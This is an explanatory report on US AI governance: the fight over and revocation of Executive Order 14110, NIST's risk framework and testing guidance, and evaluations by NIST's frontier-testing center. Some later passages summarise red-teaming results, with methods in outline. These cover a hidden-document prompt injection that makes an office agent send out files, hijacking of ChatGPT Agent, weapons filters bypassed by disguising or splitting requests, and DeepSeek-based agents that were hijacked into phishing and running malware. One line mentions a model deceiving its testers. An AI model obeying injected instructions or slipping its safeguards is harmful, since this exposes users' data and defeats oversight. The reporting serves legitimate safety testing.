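Critics in Congress and at think tanks focused on the use of the Defense Production Act. In December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called it inconsistent and concerning, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). She pointed out that Biden had not used the same powers to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. By January 2024, technology lobbyists and conservative activists had joined Republican lawmakers in attacking the reporting requirement. According to the summary in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024), the administration replied that AI posed a national security threat serious enough to justify using the Act.

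Critics set out the legal objection more fully at a House hearing in March 2024. Representative Nancy Mace called the reporting requirement "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal", according to the House transcript, and cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states. She argued that the country was not at war and that the new powers had no natural end, because AI would not go away. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the committee that Biden had turned a law for encouraging production into an "expansive regulatory edict", according to the institute's *Testimony in Review*. Committee members disagreed about whether the order was an abuse of power, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

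The reporting provisions of Executive Order 14110 required companies to disclose test results, and the order directed NIST to write guidance for tests that developers would conduct themselves. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, misdescribed the order when she warned in testimony that developers would have to submit to red-teaming run by the government.

Commerce set out its legal case in its proposed rule in the Federal Register. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, which the Act defines to include homeland security, so the power also applies in peacetime. Commerce said that makers of aircraft, tanks, surveillance equipment and security software were already using AI, and that the government needed to know which companies could supply advanced models and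 whether those models were reliable and hard to attack. It also said the government had to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

This argument works well for the January survey, which resembles the bureau's earlier studies of other industries. It is less convincing for a permanent duty to report dangerous capabilities. Commerce could connect such reports to the supply of military equipment, but their more obvious purpose was to monitor a risky technology, and Congress had not passed a law for that purpose. No court had settled the question when Trump revoked the order.

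Biden also could not fund the new tasks by executive order. He acknowledged this by making the Department of Energy's testbed work, and a program to train 500 researchers, depend on "available appropriations". In its July 2024 statement, the White House counted more than 200 hires under a government-wide AI recruitment drive, including some for Homeland Security. But most of the new spending it itemized was for National Science Foundation research and education programs, which did little to pay for model testing at NIST.

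Critics also thought the administration was moving too quickly to consult properly. After a hearing in December 2023, the Republican-led House Oversight Committee complained in its *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023) that the White House was issuing AI policy, including nearly 150 requirements in the order, with too little input from industry. The agencies' record of meeting deadlines only partly answers this complaint, since an agency can meet a deadline by consulting less. NIST responded sensibly to the same pressure by releasing a draft on misuse and asking for comments, even though this left the guidance unfinished.

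### The revocation and what survived it

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with 77 other orders and memoranda. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) gives general reasons for the revocations but none specific to AI. Three days later, Trump gave an AI-specific reason when he described some existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation.

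That later order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), required officials to identify existing agency actions that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI, rather than cancelling them automatically. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. If this took time, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The budget office also had 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

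Work that did not depend on a continuing presidential instruction was the most likely to last. NIST's companion guides, which were voluntary publications under a mandate from Congress, remained available. The Department of Energy kept its laboratories, staff expertise and testing tools. NIST's center for testing frontier models also survived, under a new name, because the Biden administration had set it up within NIST rather than through the revoked order.

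The revocation ended the instructions that would have required further work. Commerce no longer had to collect reports from developers, and the White House no longer had to push for mandatory infrastructure guidelines. The revocation also ended the order's requirements for Homeland Security's yearly reports on DNA screening and for annual assessments of AI risks in each infrastructure sector.

Commerce kept its power to survey industry after the revocation. Congress granted that power in the Defense Production Act, and President Obama delegated it to Commerce in a 2012 order that was not among the 78 items on Trump's revocation list. The department could therefore have sent AI developers another mandatory survey, though it would have faced the same dispute over the Act's scope.

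## NIST's risk framework and its guidance on testing

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, nine months before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The framework outlasted the order because NIST wrote it under an act of Congress. It mainly explains how organizations that build or use AI can assign responsibility, look for risks, test for them and decide what to do about them. NIST has since written more technical documents about testing, most of which are still drafts.

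### One system through the four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It groups risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organization's policies and responsibilities, Map covers what a system is for and what could go wrong, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides these functions into 72 subcategories, each a short description of something the organization should have in place.

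Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries, the notes from which a patient's family doctor learns what happened in the hospital and which drugs to continue. The figures below are hypothetical, but the steps follow NIST's subcategories.

Under Govern, the hospital makes its executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and trains the staff who will use them. Because the tool comes from an outside supplier, the hospital also plans what doctors will do if the supplier's system fails.

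Under Map, staff write down what the tool is for, who will use it and what it cannot do. They list the ways it could cause harm and estimate how likely and how serious each one would be. The worst is a summary with the wrong drug or dose. The hospital then sets its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear, at five seriously wrong drafts per 1,000, since a doctor will read every draft before it goes out. It also makes a first decision about whether to go ahead.

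Under Measure, the hospital starts with the most serious risk and records any risks it cannot measure. Doctors who did not help develop the tool compare 1,000 drafts with the patients' records and find 20 serious errors, four times the tolerance. They also check whether the tool makes more mistakes for some groups of patients and whether it exposes private information.

Under Manage, the hospital decides what to do about the result. NIST lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk as possible responses. The hospital could avoid this one by letting doctors write the summaries as before, an alternative of the kind NIST tells organizations to consider. Instead, the hospital mitigates the risk by having the supplier copy the drug list directly from the pharmacy's records. A second check of 1,000 drafts finds three serious errors, and the hospital puts the tool into use. It gives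 someone the authority to switch the tool off, sets up a way for doctors to report mistakes, and tells the people affected when an error gets through. It uses the doctors' reports in the next round of mapping and testing.

A hospital could do much less than this and still say it used the framework. NIST writes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that some organizations may choose to apply only some of the categories.

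### The generative AI profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular technology, industry or use. Executive Order 14110 required NIST to write one for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The resulting profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), came out that July and describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. These include false statements presented with confidence, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, leaks of personal data, easier hacking, and sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. The profile suggests more than 200 actions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

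Those actions are narrower in scope than the list of risks. They mainly address governance, the origin of content, testing before release and disclosure of incidents, the only four topics that the public working group advising NIST considered.

NIST also limited the profile to risks for which it had evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. On biological weapons, it relied on studies in which language models gave little more help than an ordinary search engine. Those studies all predate July 2024, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. NIST anticipated this and recommended continued monitoring. Still, a guide that covers only risks with existing evidence will tend to be out of date on the fastest-growing ones.

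### The 2025 instruction and the 2026 draft

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The instruction appears under a heading about free speech and American values.

The 72 subcategories contain less of this material than the instruction implies, and none mentions misinformation or climate change. One category of Govern calls for diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risk, a subcategory of Map calls for demographic diversity among the people who study a system's context, and a subcategory of Measure covers the environmental impact of training and running models. The generative AI profile discusses misinformation and lists environmental impacts and harmful bias among its 12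 risks, but the plan names only the framework.

Another subcategory of Measure calls for organizations to evaluate fairness and bias. It isn't clear whether the White House meant to remove this too. Removing it would have a practical drawback, because a difference in error rates between groups is a measurable fault in a product, as NIST's own face recognition tests have shown.

On 9 December 2026, NIST released a draft of the framework's successor, the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework, or SI RMF 2.0 (NIST, 2026). According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), the draft keeps the four functions and 72 subcategories, and organizations that already follow version 1.0 will not have to change much. Because the number of subcategories is unchanged, NIST probably reworded the entries on diversity and the environment instead of deleting them.

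The draft covers generative AI and agents more fully. It clarifies roles within an organization, ties the four functions more closely to the stages of an AI system's life cycle, and puts more emphasis on risk management as a way to gain AI's benefits. These changes are modest, although under NIST's numbering rule a new first digit marks a major revision. NIST is taking comments until 8 February 2027. Like version 1.0, the new framework is voluntary.

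### Evidence of uptake

Texas and Colorado wrote the framework into their AI laws, which is some of the best evidence that people take it seriously, though Colorado may drop the reference. Companies that rely on the legal defense in the Texas law have good reason to want version 2.0 to be compatible with the first.

Federal agencies have also built on the framework. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), as saved that January, lists a State Department profile on AI and human rights. gHale reports that NIST used more than three years of user feedback for the new draft.

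This evidence does not show how many organizations follow the framework or how many of its 72 subcategories a typical organization applies. It shows even less about whether the framework makes AI systems safer. In 2023 NIST left that question to future work, including how to measure any improvement in the systems. By contrast, NIST publishes error rates for face recognition, which can be compared from year to year to see whether the technology has improved.

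### Can an organization fail?

The framework contains no thresholds, so it is hard to see how an organization could fail to comply. The hospital in the example chose a limit of five serious errors per 1,000 drafts. Another hospital could choose 30, start using the same tool after the first test, which found 20, and follow the framework just as faithfully. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and it leaves the choice of metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgment. Under one subcategory, a system's remaining risk must not exceed the tolerance, but the organization that wants to use the system sets that tolerance.

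NIST's firmest guidance is that when catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage them. But NIST offers no test for deciding when a risk is catastrophic, and a developer that thinks its model is safe can continue.

Defenders of the framework usually reply that people use it because it is flexible. NIST wrote it for organizations of every size and in every sector, and no single error limit would suit both a hospital and a music recommendation service. NIST instead tells organizations to follow the limits that regulators and industries already have and to set reasonable ones where none exist. Congress also asked for a voluntary framework, so organizations could ignore a stricter one.

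This is a good reply for most users of the framework, but it is weaker for frontier models. Only a few companies make them, the models pose similar dangers, and most of the people at risk have no say in how much risk is tolerated, so a common limit would be more practical and more useful. The reply is also weaker where a state rewards compliance, because a court then has to decide what counts as complying.

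The objection goes slightly too far, because a hospital that set no risk tolerance, ran no tests and kept no records would plainly not be following the framework. Outsiders can therefore identify a company that skips the process, but not one that completes it carefully and then makes a reckless decision.

### Guidance for people who test models

Any limit, whoever sets it, is only useful if someone can test whether a system meets it. The framework says little about how to do this. The AI Action Plan asked NIST to publish guidelines that federal agencies could use for their own evaluations and to help develop the science of measuring AI models. NIST had already begun some of this work under President Biden. The main technical documents stood as follows in December 2026:

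| Document | Subject | What it asks of an evaluator or developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful models | Work out likely misuses, measure the risk and reduce it | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Choose, run and report benchmark tests soundly | Draft, early 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics | State the statistical model behind a result | Final, early 2026 |
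| AI 800-4 | Monitoring after release | No set procedure; reviews current practices and problems | Final, early 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Uplift | Measure how much a model improves people's performance | First draft, 24 November 2026 |
| SP 2400-102 | Attacks on AI systems | Describe attacks and defenses in common terms | Draft, 9 November 2026 |
| IR 8621 | Incidents | No set procedure; reports on a workshop | Final, 2 November 2026 |

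All seven documents are voluntary. The finalized ones are a method paper, a review and a workshop report, while the guidance on how developers should test for dangerous capabilities is in draft.

### Misuse

AI 800-1 is the NIST document most directly concerned with dangerous models, and its second draft is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). According to TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the advice is mainly for a model's initial developer and covers steps from threat modeling and evaluation to monitoring, response and disclosure.

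Threat modeling means working out who might misuse a model, for what purpose and with what resources. It comes first because it determines which tests are worth running. If the concern is a criminal with basic programming skills who wants to write ransomware, the evaluator should test how much the model helps someone with those skills write it.

NIST revised the first draft after public comments and added two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse, according to FR Tracker, a site that reproduces Federal Register notices. SIIA, a software industry association, criticized the draft, arguing that developers did not yet have good ways to measure misuse risk and that NIST should label a practice "aspirational" if it could not supply technical guidance for it. This request was reasonable, because developers cannot measure a risk if nobody knows how, and the label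 would also show researchers where the gaps are.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, approved of the second draft's clearer statement of its limits. CDT (2025) noted that the guidelines do not help developers prevent improper bias or unlawful discrimination, and accepted that one document could not cover every important risk.

NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump revoked the order that had requested it, and took comments until 15 March. It had not published a final version by December 2026. Developers can follow the draft, but legislators and purchasing officials are less likely to require a text that NIST may still change.

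### Benchmarks and their margins of error

In early 2026, NIST's center for testing frontier models released a draft of AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that software scores). The draft overlaps with a preliminary consensus among government bodies from ten members of an international network on AI measurement, including Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the European Union. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), members met AI companies and technical organizations in San Diego in December 2025. The network published a list of key practices and open questions two months later.

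Agreement on testing practices matters because small choices can greatly change a score. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a programming task at each attempt. Its expected score is 30% if the evaluator allows one attempt, but about 83% (1 − 0.7^5) if the evaluator allows five independent attempts and counts any success. Both figures are correct, but a reader who does not know the number of attempts cannot interpret either one. The higher figure may be more relevant to misuse, since an attacker can keep trying.

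A score also needs a margin of error. In AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluations are more statistically valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a model for analyzing the results. A simple case shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose an AI model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 70%. If the questions are unrelated to each other, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 0.032

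where p is the score and n the number of questions. The margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 times the standard error, or about ±6 percentage points. The model's true accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 76%.

Benchmark questions often come in groups, such as ten questions about the same document. A model that misreads the document will probably get several of them wrong, so ten related questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. The within-group correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the answers in a group go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the model always gets all of them right or all of them wrong. With m questions in each group, the variance (the square of the standard error) is larger by a factor of

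1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the 200 questions come in 20 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, this factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 200 questions then provide about as much information as 54 unrelated ones. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of 3.7, or about 1.9, which widens it to ±12 points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 58% to 82%.

An evaluator who ignored the groups would report about half the real uncertainty. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model above 80% accuracy, the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model was almost certainly below that threshold.

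The hospital has a similar problem. Its second check found three serious errors in 1,000 drafts, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 0.6 to almost nine per 1,000, so the tool may still exceed the hospital's tolerance of five. The hospital would need to check several thousand more drafts to be reasonably sure whether it does.

### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

The margins above apply if the evaluator wants to know how well the model would do on a wider class of similar questions. If the evaluator only wants to know how well it does on these 200, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. The only uncertainty comes from the model, which may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

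Suppose the model always gets half of the 200 questions right, always gets a tenth of them wrong, and has an even chance on the rest. Its average accuracy is again 70%. If the questions are unrelated, the margins are:

| What the evaluator wants to know | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 200 questions | ±4.4 points | ±1.4 points |
| Accuracy on the wider class | ±6.4 points | ±4.8 points |

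Repeated runs soon give a precise answer about the 200 questions. They help much less with the wider class, because ten runs of the same questions do not show how the model would handle different ones. Even with unlimited runs, the margin for the wider class would stay at about ±4.6 points unless the evaluator added new questions.

For safety, the wider class is usually what matters, because criminals won't limit themselves to the questions in a benchmark. But the calculation for the wider class assumes that the 200 questions are a fair sample of it. Benchmark developers rarely draw questions at random from a well-defined class, and instead write the ones they can think of and can score. If the model has also seen some of the questions in training, its score may be accurate for the benchmark but much too high as an estimate of its wider ability. No formula for the margin of error corrects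 for either problem.

More elaborate statistical models can extract more information from the same data. A common one gives each AI model an ability, a, and each question a difficulty, d, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

1/(1 + e^(d − a))

An AI model with an ability of 1 then has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. An evaluator who fits this formula to the results of many AI models can tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or from hard questions. The evaluator can also spot a question that strong models miss and weak ones get right, which may mean that the answer key is wrong. The results depend on how well the formula describes the models' behavior, so the evaluator needs to disclose the formula and let others check it.

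### Measuring uplift

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft SP 2400-801, a guide to uplift studies. These studies often have large margins of error.

Take the earlier example of two groups of 100 novices, in which 30 succeeded with a model's help and 20 without it. The standard error of the ten-point difference is

√(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) ≈ 0.061

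which gives a margin of about ±12 points. The study is therefore consistent with an uplift of 22 points and also with none at all. An evaluator who wanted a margin of ±5 points would need about 570 people in each group. A study of that size is slow and expensive, and the developer may have released a stronger model by the time it ends.

Small studies are easy to misread. If a developer finds "no significant uplift" among a few dozen participants, the model may be safe, or the study may have been too small to detect the danger. Publishing the margin of error with the result would help readers tell the difference.

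### Monitoring after release

Some failures are too rare for any practical test to find before release. If a model fails badly in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. Once the model handles a million conversations a day, the same failure happens in about 100 of them.

NIST's framework already calls on organizations to monitor AI systems in use. AI 800-4, which NIST based on workshops with practitioners and a systematic literature review, describes current monitoring methods and the difficulties people have with them.

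False alarms make monitoring difficult. Suppose a monitoring program catches 90 of the 100 daily failures but also flags 1% of the harmless conversations. It will raise about 10,090 alerts a day, of which fewer than 1% are real. Staff must then either read thousands of harmless conversations, which is costly and intrudes on users' privacy, or make the program less sensitive and miss more failures. A face recognition operator faces the same tradeoff when choosing a threshold, but NIST has no hidden collection of labeled conversations with which to compare monitoring products.

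### Attacks

Unless evaluators agree on what to call attacks, two teams testing a system's defenses may report the same weakness under different names, or different weaknesses under the same name. The draft of SP 2400-102, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November, provides a taxonomy and a glossary. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it also describes defenses. The new draft concentrates on AI agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026.

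An attacker might hide instructions in a document so that an office agent will read them and send out confidential files. The attack takes place after the developer has released the system, and its goal is to steal information. The attacker must put the document where the agent will find it, but does not need to know how the model works internally. Recording these details helps an evaluator see what a test has left out. For instance, a team that has tried only attacks through the user's own messages has learned nothing about this one. The taxonomy does not specify how many attacks to try or what success rate is acceptable.

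NIST is also adapting its general cybersecurity guidance for organizations that use AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published that December, adds AI-specific priorities to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), thinks the profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and people who sue over poor security. That is plausible because many organizations already know the Cybersecurity Framework, though a preliminary draft is a weak basis for a lawsuit.

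### Incidents

NIST's work on incidents is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere, and published the findings as IR 8621 on 2 November. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or a system's unintended actions. It describes current practices and gaps in preparation. The report is final, but it records what participants said and does not set out a procedure for responding to an incident.

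NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its guide to handling computer security incidents, and to consider new resources for model developers. Its center for testing frontier models has separately published key practices for incidents that happen while a developer is training or evaluating a model. A model can cause harm before its release, when ordinary product monitoring has not started.

The workshop report also calls for clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. If the hospital's tool began putting wrong doses into its summaries, the hospital would see the mistakes first, the supplier would control the software, and a third company might have trained the underlying model. Each would have part of the evidence, and NIST has not yet worked out which of them should collect it, warn other hospitals or decide when the tool is safe to use again.

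## NIST's center for testing frontier models

NIST's center for testing frontier models puts the agency's guidance into practice. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI), according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The Miami Herald reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026, but the public has seen only a handful.

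### What the developers agreed to

AISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements allowed the institute to receive major new models from each company before and after release. It would also do joint research on testing and suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart, UK AISI.

In May 2026 the center, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for pre-deployment evaluations and "targeted research", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They build on earlier partnerships, which the center had renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)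 called the new agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

NIST announced the agreements without publishing their texts, so the best evidence of what access they give comes from the center's test reports. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, the center says it tested three of the American models it used for comparison with their system-level safeguards off. These safeguards are filters outside the model that block dangerous requests and answers, and ordinary customers cannot switch them off. One of the three models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had at first given only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding software flaws.

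This access is valuable because a filter can hide what a model can do. But the center used the American models through cloud services and did not hold copies of them. It also left in place the safeguards that developers train into the models, so a model could still refuse a task it was capable of doing. The scores may therefore understate what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

Testing through cloud services also requires CAISI to send its test questions outside its control, a problem NIST avoids in its face recognition tests. CAISI's research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for working with data while keeping it private, may eventually help solve this problem.

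The center cannot block a release. A developer can decline to submit a model, or launch it while the center is still testing, without breaking any law. If the center finds a serious danger, it can tell the company and other agencies. Transformer's July 2026 essay *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that American testing of frontier models has "little influence over real outcomes". That is fair for releases, but the center has had some influence on how companies repair their products.

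### The joint tests of late 2024

Under the first agreements, AISI and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before each model's public release, and published the results. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and the ability to write software and develop AI.

In the cyber part of the o1 test, AISI used 40 public challenges in which a model must break into a program or crack a code. The model solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. With only 40 challenges, the margin of error on o1's score is about ±15 percentage points, so the percentages alone are weak evidence that it was better. The task-by-task results are stronger evidence, because o1 solved every challenge that any of the comparison models had solved, and three cryptography challenges that none of them had.

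AISI also tried publicly known jailbreaks on Claude, which are ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards, and most of them worked. Anthropic had the results before it released the model on 22 October 2024, but its customers could not see this finding until the institutes published it on 19 November.

These models are far behind those of late 2026, and their scores now matter only as history. The format of the reports matters more. AISI tested an American company's model for dangerous abilities before its release, then published a report with the model's name and scores. The center has not published another such report on an American model.

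AISI also began chairing a government taskforce that November. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, including the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency, Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories. Members contribute expertise and equipment that a measurement agency lacks, and carry out joint red-teaming. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

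### What changed in June 2025

In early 2025, the institute narrowly escaped major cuts and had no part in an AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead renamed the institute CAISI, and complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security.

The center kept its voluntary agreements and testing under the new mission. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to focus on "demonstrable" risks, with cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons as the main examples. The center must also lead assessments of adversaries' AI systems, including checks for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to take control) and foreign influence, and it must represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

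MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, saw the renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission. That seems right for the center's internal work. It kept testing American models under agreements, the taskforce grew, and the partnership with UK AISI continued. The center's public work changed much more, as its reports shifted from American models to Chinese ones.

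The word "demonstrable" could also limit the center's work. A risk that nobody has yet demonstrated, such as a future model that deceives its testers, is harder to fit into this mission than a cyberattack. The extent of this limit is unclear because most of the center's tests are unpublished.

### Flaws in American products

In 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find weaknesses in their products and safeguards. Both companies described the results that September.

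CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and websites for its user. According to OpenAI, a skilled attacker could have combined them with an attack on the AI itself to control the computer session remotely and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

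The case shows why a tester needs expertise in both conventional software security and AI. CAISI's staff at first thought the conventional software flaws were useless to an attacker because other defenses blocked their use. The flaws became dangerous only once the testers had also hijacked the AI agent, which a conventional security team might not have tried.

Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several versions of the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with weapons, along with information about how the filters worked. The testers got past the filters in several ways, including disguising harmful requests in code and splitting them into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic said it repaired the specific weaknesses. It redesigned part of the system after one general-purpose jailbreak, because a patch for that attack alone would not have stopped similar ones.

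These fixes are probably the center's clearest practical successes, and they required no legal power. But each company had good commercial reasons to fix the flaws, so the fixes are weaker evidence of what a company would do if the center found a danger it could remove only by delaying a profitable model. The accounts of the fixes also come mainly from the companies.

### The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation

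On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1). It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

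The performance gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

To test security, CAISI used hidden instructions to try to hijack AI agents in a simulated office. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow those instructions. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware. In a separate test with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

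CAISI also tested for censorship by asking politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI had downloaded the models and ran them on its own computers, so DeepSeek must have built this behavior into the models. Moving a DeepSeek model to an American server would not remove the behavior.

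Some of these comparisons are open to good objections. The censorship test covered only one government's narratives, so models from that country were always likely to do worse on it. It would be more informative alongside a test of how models handle claims by other governments, including the American one. Adoption measures commercial success and has little to do with safety. Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, which made the evaluation look like trade promotion to people who were already suspicious of it.

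Another problem is that CAISI often compares a bare model with a finished product. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and CAISI tests the downloaded copy, while most American models come as a service with extra filters. In its later GLM-5.2 report, CAISI acknowledges that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully, though a business choosing between the two would still want to know that the downloadable model comes without filters.

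None of these objections explains the twelvefold difference in hijacking. The cost comparison uses only one American model, so it is the most open to the criticism that the center chose a convenient rival, and the center's next DeepSeek evaluation reversed the result.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026) published the method and result on 1 May. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains, and the table gives six of the benchmarks.

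| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
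| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall ability, in points | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI calculated the overall figure by fitting the standard formula, which relates a model's ability to a question's difficulty, to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so one unit of ability in the formula equals about 174 points.

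GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6, which is 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, about 76%.

CAISI then converted the gap in points into a gap in months. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew trend lines through the best American and Chinese models over time, and these were also roughly eight months apart.

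The uncertainty in the score has little effect on this estimate. If the American frontier gained about 460 points in eight months, or about 58 a month, an error of 28 points amounts to about two weeks. The choice of benchmarks matters much more. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

V4 Pro kept up with Opus 4.6 on well-known science and mathematics tests but fell far behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and has kept private, and on the ARC puzzles, most of which developers cannot see. One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which uses public challenges. The model may be weaker at long tasks with many steps.

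CAISI also gave each of the five domains equal weight, so one hacking benchmark, with a score estimated from part of the test, counted as much as three mathematics benchmarks together. A different weighting could be just as reasonable and would give a different number of months. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have chosen them to make DeepSeek look bad. But outsiders cannot check the questions in PortBench.

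The eight-month figure also covers only models that the public could use. It excludes Mythos Preview and any other models that American companies were holding back, so the gap between the two countries' best models was probably larger.

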